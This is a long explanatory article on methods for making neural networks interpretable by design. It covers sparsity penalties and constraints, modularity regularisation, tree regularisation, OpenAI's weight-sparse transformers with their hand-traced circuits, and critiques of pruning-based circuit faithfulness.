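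But gradient descent can't find that solution by following the count. The count is 2 whether w₂ is 0.4, 0.39 or 0.01. Its slope is zero except where a weight is zero, where the count jumps and has no slope, so the penalty never moves a weight. In 2018, in work cited in the survey by Gao and colleagues, Louizos, Welling and Kingma got round this by attaching a random switch to each weight and penalising the expected number of switches that are on. A switch that is on 90% of the time adds 0.9 to the penalty, and one on 89% of the time adds 0.89, so gradient descent has a slope to follow.

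### Setting a price or setting a limit

A penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the network's complexity. Training keeps a connection if it lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. A hard constraint sets a limit that holds no matter how much accuracy would improve without it. For example, a designer who wants at most half of the weights to be nonzero can reset the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero after every training step. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers follow a rule of this type.

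Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who have a definite requirement should state it as a constraint rather than a penalty. Nobody can tell from the penalty weight λ how sparse the network will be, so people have to guess a value, train, measure the result and try again. In one example, they wanted an image classifier with at least 50% of its weights at zero. Getting within a percentage point of that level took seven complete training runs with a penalty and one with a constraint.

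Sometimes no strength works. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x between 0 and 90 degrees, a task loss of cos x, and a requirement that sin x stay below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted answer is x = 30°, with a task loss of 0.87. The penalised version minimises

cos x + λ sin x

and this curve bulges upwards in the middle, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends. With λ below 1 the answer is 90°, which breaks the limit. With λ above 1 it is 0°, which satisfies the limit with room to spare but gives the worst possible task loss. Training never arrives at 30°. The loss of a real neural network isn't bowl-shaped either, so the same thing can happen there, and people would have to solve the constrained problem first to find out.

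To illustrate how people can train under a constraint, they use one of the simplest methods, which lets the strength change during training. After each step,

λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured value − limit))

where η is a step size. The strength rises while the network is over the limit and falls once it is under. On the cosine example this does reach 30°, provided the updates are damped enough to settle.

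*Dive into Deep Learning*, by contrast, describes penalties as much more robust in practice than exact satisfaction of a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and the preference for readable structure is often soft. A regulator can set a permitted error rate, but nobody knows how many connections a network can have before people stop understanding it. A limit of 50% makes a claim about sparsity easy to check, but it is still a guess about readability.

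### Few connections or few active units

A designer who asks for sparsity has to specify what should be zero. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units feeds another layer of 1,000, giving a million possible connections. If training leaves 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, 1,000 connections remain. They are the same for every input, and there are few enough for a person to draw them all.

Penalising the average size of the activations, instead of the weights, can make activations sparse, so that only a few units are active on any one input. If 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, all million connections may remain, but when 10 units are active, only 10,000 connections carry a signal. A different input may use a different 10,000. This makes a single answer easier to explain, since most units played no part in it, but the network as a whole stays as densely connected as before.

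Some designs encourage selective activation through the architecture instead of the loss. In a gated linear unit, the network multiplies each value by a learned gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, so it can reduce a unit's output more for some inputs than for others. The gates rarely close completely, and Gao and colleagues note in their survey that such units don't enforce strict sparsity. Softmax linear units take a similar approach by making the units in a layer compete.

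Neither kind of sparsity guarantees that a unit has one meaning. A unit with two incoming connections can still respond to two unrelated things, one through each connection.

### Rewarding separate modules

A network can also be called simple if it divides into modules that people can study one at a time. Filan and five colleagues reported in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that trained networks often divide into clusters of units more readily than networks with random weights, and that certain training methods can increase this tendency with little loss of accuracy. They tested these methods on basic layered networks.

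*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) describes a training method inspired by brains. Ordinary penalties don't depend on where a unit is in its layer, so they don't encourage units that work together to be near each other. This method places the units in space and penalizes longer connections more. It also occasionally swaps units to find a better arrangement. Liu, Gan and Tegmark found visible modules in networks trained this way on many simple tasks, such as symbolic formulas.

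Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a measure that is easier to compute. They divide the units on each side of a layer into k clusters and ask how much of the weight stays inside them:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all squared weights)

The table below shows the weights from units A–D to units E–H. One cluster contains A, B, E and F, and the other contains C, D, G and H.

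| | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The squared weights inside each of the two clusters add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the four connections between clusters add 4, so C = 20/24, or about 0.83. C would be 1 if no connections crossed between the clusters, and 0.5 if all weights were the same size. Because the weights are squared, one large crossing lowers C more than several small ones with the same total weight. If a single connection of weight 2 replaced two of the crossings of weight 1, C would fall to 20/26, or about 0.77.

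During training, Golechha and colleagues subtract λC from the task loss, because a larger C is better. They first tried an algorithm that looks for natural clusters in a network. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best division into two clusters gave a C of only about 0.6. Starting from the algorithm's clusters also gave no lasting advantage. They ended up dividing each layer by hand before training into equal blocks of neighbouring units, usually four blocks per layer, and letting training determine what the units in each block do.

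The penalty raises C substantially. For the small language model Pythia-70m, divided into four clusters, C rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes of further training. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while all its parts became completely clustered. An image network trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified more than 95% of the pictures in each class. A network that small rarely does so well on photographs it hasn't seen, so the figure is probably for the training images. The penalty may reduce performance in larger models, since the paper notes that Gemma, another language model, did better on chemistry questions without it.

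They then measured the circuits for each CIFAR-10 class by removing weights for as long as performance held up. Without the penalty, the circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average, ranging from 33% more for aeroplanes to 90% more for dogs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average increase was about 38%. Smaller circuits leave less to read, but some of the reduction may just be the penalty's own effect, measured a second time. With four equal clusters, three quarters of a layer's possible connections run between clusters, and the penalty has already pushed those towards zero.

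The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect simpler features. The number of nearly independent directions that a layer of n units can hold grows exponentially with n, which makes superposition possible. The theorem it uses guarantees room for up to e^(ε²n/8) directions if they can overlap by about ε. For ε = 0.5, that is about 8.9 million directions in a layer of 512 units, but only about 218 in total if the layer is split into four separate clusters of 128. However, the second figure counts only features that lie within one cluster, and a network can still spread a feature over several. The paper also acknowledges that modularity reduces the network's expressive power somewhat.

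### What the modules turned out to do

An early version of this work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that the method improved interpretability on automated measures. Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025. The revised 2025 paper no longer claims that modules are more specialised, and its results show why such a claim is easy to make.

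To test for specialisation, Golechha and colleagues switched off clusters in the CIFAR-10 network. One cluster could recognise trucks with the other three switched off, and the network failed on trucks when only that cluster was off. Clusters also specialised when they cut an ordinary network into clusters and ran the same test, so the truck result alone doesn't show that the training caused the specialisation. In Gemma, they found hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry problem, with or without the penalty.

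For GPT-2 and Pythia, they report that a single cluster could rarely handle an example alone in either the ordinary or the penalised model. An appendix seems to contradict this, with about 30% of examples needing more than one cluster in the ordinary model and only about 1% in the penalised one, so the evidence on language models remains unclear. Specialisation might also exist at a finer level than they tested.

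Earlier work suggests that separating a network into parts may not achieve much by itself. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman joined two dense sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. The sub-networks took on different functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

C also doesn't measure the signals that pass through the weights. Some units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a designer multiplies such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function. But if the unit sends most of its signal to other clusters, C for the outgoing layer goes up. A network can therefore look more modular even though its parts exchange the same signals.

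### Networks that a small tree can imitate

An older method, tree regularisation, trains networks that a small decision tree can imitate. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) used it in *Beyond Sparsity* because they wanted doctors to be able to work through a model's reasoning by hand. People can do this with a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's oxygen level is below some value. This work had encouraged Filan.

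To compute the penalty, software fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, then calculates the average number of questions needed to reach a prediction in the tree. If 60% of patients need one question and 40% need three, the penalty is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

Fitting a tree involves discrete choices, so this penalty has no gradient either. Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the average number of questions from the first network's weights. This estimate has a gradient, and they kept it accurate by regularly fitting real trees and retraining the second network. Retraining only once every 25 passes through the data added little to the training time.

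The tree-regularisation experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, records of 53,236 patients with HIV, and recordings of 630 English speakers. The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). On the sepsis task, with trees of 2 to 10 questions, tree regularisation scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than L1 or L2 penalties (L2 penalises the sum of squared weights). On an artificial task, it reached an AUC of about 0.9 with trees that used 10 questions on average, while networks with the other penalties needed more than 25, so small weights evidently don't imply reasoning that people can follow.

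A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees. The tree for predicting mechanical ventilation used four measures of breathing quality, which he found sensible. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital gave high risks to some young patients with no organ failure and low risks to others whose organs were failing. These predictions led to hypotheses about information missing from the data, much as Rudin's simple models exposed faults in the power company's records.

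The method did less well on the speech task, which was to detect stop sounds, such as "b" and "g", where the speaker briefly blocks the flow of air. Shah told Filan that the network scored about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75, so the tree's lead over guessing was only a little over half the network's. Shah considered this the most typical neural-network task of the set, though still far simpler than recognising speech, and took the result as a sign that the method works only on simple problems. Filan agreed that it didn't work that well, but said this was the first paper in its line and later methods might do better.

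The tree also only approximates the network. They gave the same answer on 85% of test examples in the speech task and on 81% to 93% in the medical tasks. If stop sounds are rare, even a tree that always answered "no" would agree with the network most of the time. The penalty makes the network easier to explain afterwards, but the tree is still a post-hoc explanation by the causal test in the survey by Gao and colleagues, because changing the tree wouldn't change the network's output.

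Later work no longer required one small tree for all inputs. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that a single tree may fit badly in many fields, and that forcing the network to resemble one greatly increases its errors. They let experts first divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive-care patients, then penalised the tree for each region separately. They reported better predictions with simpler decision rules than other penalties gave. The improvement depends on people knowing which regions matter, so the method reintroduces some hand-specified structure.

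An earlier mixed design, from 2017, used a hidden Markov model to make the basic prediction and a tree-regularised network to correct it. For predicting ventilation, this combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with 28 questions on average, while the network alone needed 60. Those 28 questions explain only the correction, so a reader must also understand the hidden Markov model.

### Does a convenient measure track understanding?

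In all these methods, the designer specifies a form and training determines the content. C, for example, does not determine what a cluster computes. Someone still has to work out what the surviving parts mean, so the usefulness of these methods depends largely on whether the form people can measure also helps them understand the network.

Filan thought that regularising for transparency would be easier with a simple, mathematical method. Shah agreed in one sense, since people can program a neat definition and use gradient descent to raise or lower the resulting number. But he saw no particular reason why a more mathematical definition should make a network easier for people to understand.

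Most of the later evidence favours Shah. Golechha and colleagues pushed their measure close to its maximum, but the modules' functions didn't become clearer. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange and colleagues (2022) compared methods that group units by the inputs they respond to with methods that group them by their effect on outputs. Methods of the same type usually produced similar groups, but the two types produced quite different ones. Both ways of grouping give reasonable mathematical definitions of a module, so a designer has to choose between them. Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and which engineers normally use to improve accuracy, raised modularity far more than penalties on the weights did. Gao and colleagues conclude in their survey that sparsity and modularity are unreliable proxies for human interpretability.

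Tree regularisation comes closest to measuring human effort, since it counts the steps a person would take. It is also the least convenient measure, because it needs a second network to supply a gradient. Filan's point applies here, since a measure that nobody can optimise doesn't shape a network. The count also doesn't measure whether the tree's questions make sense. A tree with questions about blood oxygen can have the same average path length as one with questions about the brightness of a pixel. Wu and colleagues left inputs such as pixels to future work.

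The transformer that learned modular addition shows how much work remains. Golechha and colleagues compared its internal patterns with those researchers had found in an ordinary network, and concluded that both had learned the same Fourier method. They expect the clustered version to be easier to search because each part interacts with fewer others. But they recognised the method because other people had already spent a long time decoding it.

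## What did training with almost all weights at zero show?

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published small language models in which almost every weight is zero. Each unit in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others. The researchers expected a network with many more units, but only a few dozen connections per unit, to be easier to understand.

### Training under a tightening limit

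The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers. They were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. After every training step, the software keeps only the largest-magnitude weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if its next update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept.

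Training starts with every weight allowed to be nonzero, and the permitted number falls steadily over the first half of the run, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The software also restricts activations, letting about 1 in 4 be nonzero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing the hard limit on weights with the random switches of Louizos, Welling and Kingma on a small language-modelling task, and the switches gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

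Since the limit applies to nonzero weights, people can widen a model without adding more of them. A matrix that links 1,000 units to 1,000 others with 40,000 nonzero weights has 40 connections per unit. If both layers grow to 4,000 units and the matrix still has 40,000 nonzero weights, there are only 10 connections per unit, but 16 times as many possible positions for them.

One part of the model is deliberately left dense. This table adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. People can read the table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

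### Cutting out a circuit

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with a single or double quote. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They treated the model as a graph in which a node is a single unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning software learns one number per node, which determines whether the node stays. If the node is removed, the software fixes its activation at its average over the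 training text (mean ablation). The same nodes are removed for every prompt and at every position in the text.

The pruning software optimizes for both a low task loss and a small number of remaining nodes. The choice to keep or remove a node has no usable gradient, so the software uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Gao and colleagues then took the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The outcome depends heavily on the pruning settings, so they tuned these with 256 runs for each model and task.

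At equal training loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model became much worse at the task, which means the circuit was necessary. A circuit is called sufficient if it can still do the task when everything else is removed.

The factor of 16 refers to edges. Counting edges favours sparse models because their nodes have few edges by construction. A reader also has to understand the nodes, and their number may not fall by the same factor.

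At a fixed model size, extra zeros made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model improved this trade-off. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a larger model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. More training text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

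### Reading quotes and brackets

The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one unit becomes active on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which kind of closing quote the model produces.

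These two units and the two attention channels that read them have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Understanding the quote circuit is therefore not enough to understand everything its parts do. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others didn't.

The bracket circuit decides between `]` and `]]`. An attention head normally compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see, and gives more weight to better matches. In this circuit the query is almost zero and the keys are constant, so all n tokens get the same weight, 1/n. The head reads a signal that is strong at opening brackets and weak elsewhere. If we call the strong value 1 and the weak value 0, its output is

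depth signal = (number of opening brackets) ÷ n

Two layers later, another head turns this signal into a yes-or-no answer. The head has a sink, an option to attend to nothing, with a fixed score. If the depth signal is too weak to exceed that score, the head adds nothing to the output and the model produces `]`. Otherwise, the head pushes the model towards `]]`.

If the threshold is 0.15, the model correctly closes both a flat list with one opening bracket and a nested list with two after 10 tokens, because their signals are 1/10 = 0.1 and 2/10 = 0.2. If the nested list continues with 30 more numbers and commas, a programmer's counter would stay at 2, but the model's signal drops to 2/40 = 0.05, so it closes the list as if it were flat.

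The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. That model's errors on long lists varied with the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may average too. However, different mechanisms can produce the same error, and the dense models that Rai and colleagues studied had a much messier collection of parts.

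Gao and colleagues also made the sparse model fail by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The simple hand-written counter fails on that input too, but only the learned circuit fails because a list is long.

The description of the bracket circuit is incomplete. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Another 59 units and channels, with 1,217 edges, also contribute, but the researchers left them out after finding that rescaling two of the remaining nodes made up for most of the loss. They doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task as a guide.

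The third circuit tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value. When the name appears again, another head attends to that copy and moves the type to the later position. The seven channels involved have 100 edges.

The depth signal also shows why a label may not be enough to explain a unit. Its strength differs between text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, so people have to know how active it is as well as when. Gao and colleagues tested how often they could replace every activation in a circuit with one of two values. This tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, but circuits were smaller in models with fewer. Designing for small circuits may therefore produce units that are harder to describe.

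### Why sparse models cost so much

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because of how graphics processors work, even though multiplying by zero requires no computation in principle.

These chips get most of their speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 weights has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768, but the chip still fetches and multiplies the entire block.

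A program can skip the zeros by using the chip's general-purpose cores. On Nvidia's H100, those cores perform about 60 trillion operations a second, against about 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros saves time when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Even then, each useful multiplication runs at roughly a sixteenth of its speed in a dense model. Nvidia's chips also support a regular pattern of sparsity, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this can at most double the speed.

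Training adds further inefficiencies. The software computes an update for every zero weight to determine which ones should become nonzero again. It also stores running averages of past updates for every weight, and when the researchers kept only the most important averages, the models learned less well. Many units also die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input.

Better software could remove some of this waste, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks to catch up even on specialised chips. A chip that can send any weight to any place needs room for wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic. They therefore don't propose to build the most capable models this way. In the post announcing the work, they aim for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

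### Reaching models that already exist

Most people use dense models, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connected the two with bridges, small modules that convert the activations of one model into those of the other. They placed a bridge before every attention and feed-forward layer.

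During training, the bridges learned to predict the dense model's activations from the sparse model's, and vice versa. The researchers also ran hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and trained the sparse model so that the hybrids gave nearly the same output as the dense model alone. Ideally, training would cover every possible mixture of layers, but a four-layer model has eight points where a hybrid can cross, which makes 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so the researchers used only hybrids that cross once.

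Gao and colleagues gave both models a string with a double quote and found the sparse model's channel for quote type. They changed this channel as if the quote had been single and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, as it would after `while True`, but the effect was weaker. These are two hand-picked cases in a small model, and they call the results preliminary.

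There may be a cheaper way to get sparse parts from a dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse ones,

W ≈ AB

This places a new set of units between the inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs, given by a column of A, and writes to a few outputs, given by a row of B. The software finds A and B by matching the original matrix's effect on typical activations.

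Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way. The small errors in each layer accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. They lowered it to 3.44 by adjusting the nonzero values while keeping the pattern of zeros fixed. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights (26.77 million), reached 3.45, but training it took 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the decomposition.

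The saving is real for anyone who already has a dense model, but the figure for the decomposition leaves out the text used to train GPT-2. The sparse models in this comparison kept about a third of their weights, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models kept a thousandth, so it isn't clear how well the decomposition would do with so few weights. Yan and colleagues tested the decomposition on one matrix at a time in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B.

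They then extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, the decomposed model and the sparse-trained model did about equally well. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model barely hurt its performance, or even improved it, so that model apparently didn't depend on those circuits.

### Are the pruned circuits really there?

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with the value it had on other text. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass.

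A researcher who repeated the work in 2026 found more specific problems, using models trained on simple English stories and measuring circuits in nodes instead of edges. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, and matching "him" or "her" to the first of two names. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

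The researcher then invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Pruning can evidently create a behaviour by choosing what to delete.

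Other pruned circuits did real tasks differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. After pruning, it attended to all tokens equally, which gave the right answer only because the remaining channels were nearly inactive everywhere except at names. Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names after pruning, and another detected questions only in the pruned circuit.

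Such circuits can also give wrong predictions about new inputs. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender.

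Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each push a little towards the right answer and pruning removes nine of them. The total signal shrinks, but normalisation amplifies what is left, so the tenth node seems sufficient. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in another. Barez and colleagues describe a similar loophole in softmax linear units, where normalisation can restore the weak, mixed signals that the design was meant to suppress.

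According to the replication, its results show that the pruning method can produce unfaithful circuits, but they don't settle whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Unlike the original, the replication set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. In hindsight, its author thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

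This criticism is weaker against OpenAI's bracket circuit than against most circuits, because the prediction about long lists was correct in the unpruned model. A circuit created only by pruning would probably not have passed that test. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain, because it depends on the pruning method for all 20 tasks.

Another researcher, who had run into the same problem when pruning other kinds of graphs, pointed out that a large network almost always has some sets of nodes for which the effects of removal cancel out. The researcher proposed removing many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen at random or by an adversary, and requiring the circuit to work every time.

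*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), a study of image classifiers, avoided some of these faults. Zhang trained each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and stopped normalisation from amplifying what was left after pruning. Zhang compared the sizes of circuits from different models only when the circuits matched their models equally well.

Zhang made the sparse models in this study by removing 70% or 90% of the weights from an ordinary trained vision transformer and then retraining the rest. The network became twice as modular at 70% and nearly four times as modular at 90%, measured by how cleanly its weights divide into groups. Its circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. The circuits had slightly more nodes after pruning. A typical circuit used about 11,100 of 74,160 nodes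 (15.0%) in the dense model, and about 420 to 620 more in the four main pruned models.

Training a network under a limit on nonzero weights lets it organise itself around few connections, whereas removing weights from a finished network doesn't. Zhang's result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it does show that we can't infer simpler decisions from fewer edges.

### Testing one weight at a time

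A test that doesn't involve circuits avoids the problem with pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether people can describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, ran the model over a large body of text, and collected the places where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for recognising such places, for example "the current token is a number".

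To score a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight on only where the rule applies, the loss is 0.0002 above its original value, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. With the weight on only elsewhere, the loss is 0.0009 above its original value, so 10% is recovered. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so this rule scores 80%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

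The tests covered OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and the dense model Pythia-70m. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column shows the strictest test, in which a rule must hold up reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
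| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the strictest rate about sixfold. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim got the same ranking with four different language models writing the rules, but the rates moved by up to 30 percentage points, so the exact figure of 15% doesn't mean much.

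One unit in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine incoming weights. The rules grouped these weights by the length of the number, with some for single digits and others for two- or three-digit numbers. Anyone who had labelled the unit "detects digits" would have missed this distinction.

The method shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes. It may also miss weights that people could describe another way, because the rules use only a few neighbouring tokens and can't express a condition like "inside an unfinished string". Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable of the four models have no reliable short description yet.

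### Comparing sparse and dense models

People who study sparse models hope to learn about dense ones. Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds do badly on largely the same tokens, and thought it plausible that similar circuits appear in both. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) looked directly for shared parts. They trained dense and sparse transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

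Sheng and Fu's main comparison was between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. For each model, they took the ten attention heads most important to the circuit, then divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap was 0.666, about what two sets of ten would have if they shared eight. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke the ties by taking heads in the order they were listed. Both models list their heads in the same order, so this tended to select the same heads in each. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap dropped to 0.028, equivalent to sharing about half a head in ten.

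Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random choices that favoured high-scoring groups. In the examples they drew out, the dense and sparse models still moved information along a similar route, but used different components at each step. The models may therefore be similar in a way that comparing lists of their parts would miss. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they broke ties and what overlap they would expect by chance.

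A different kind of sparse model may be more useful for checking the tools people use on dense models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active units instead of the number of weights. Each feed-forward layer of their five-layer model has 8,192 units, and only the 8 most active pass on a signal. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

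A language model was used to test whether the units were readable. It described when a unit is active, then used the description to pick out new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 50% for guessing, 60.5% for a dense model with the same training loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide layers. The extra width therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain.

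Models needed surprisingly little extra width to make up for having fewer active units. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula to their losses. According to this formula, a model can go from 64 active units to 8 and keep the same loss if its layers become about 2.3 times as wide. They also extracted circuits for 15 prompts, and 14 of these needed no more than 50 units, with a median of 12. Each circuit explains one prediction on one prompt, whereas OpenAI's circuits have to work for every example of a task. The method also sets all units outside the circuit to zero, so the doubts about pruning apply here too.

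People know which units this model uses, so they can check whether a post-hoc method finds them, which they couldn't do in an ordinary language model. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's output, with a transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the layer does to its input. They gave both methods the correct total number of units and the correct number of active ones, neither of which is known for an ordinary language model. They then measured how closely the directions each method found matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465.

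## Do trained networks keep to the structure they are given?

OpenAI limited the connections in its sparse models but didn't specify what each unit should compute. Designers can instead divide a network into named parts, assign each a function, and let training set the weights inside. The risk is that the parts may not learn those functions, because training reduces a single final error that often doesn't depend on whether each part performs its assigned function.

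### Modules named "find" and "count"

In 2016 Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which assemble a new layout for every question. A parser turns the question into a small program, and the program determines which modules the network connects and in what order. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

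To check the sentence "all the dogs are black", the `find` module should pick out every dog, and `filter` should keep only the black ones. The sentence is true if the two counts match. The modules are small neural networks that usually learn only from whether the final answer was right.

Until 2020, researchers had mostly checked such modules by looking at a few examples. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured whether the modules did the jobs they were named for. In the main test, the network sees two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. Separate software draws boxes around the objects in the photographs, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so parsing mistakes couldn't affect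 the result.

For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have chosen. The F1 score combines the share of a module's chosen boxes that were right with the share of the right boxes that it chose. The highest possible score is normally 1, but the available boxes limited it to 0.89 here.

The network with the most flexible `count` module answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, only half a percentage point less than a network without modules. But its modules scored 0.11, so the program usually didn't describe how the network reached its answer.

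Suppose the sentence is "There is one black dog", and the photograph shows a black dog and a white one. The count is 1 whether `find` picks both dogs and `filter` removes the white one, or `find` picks only the black dog and `filter` passes on whatever it receives. Both versions have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the one that matches the modules' names. Subramanian and colleagues found modules that also did another module's job in this way, and a `count` module that gave the right answer, three, although `find` had produced meaningless probabilities.

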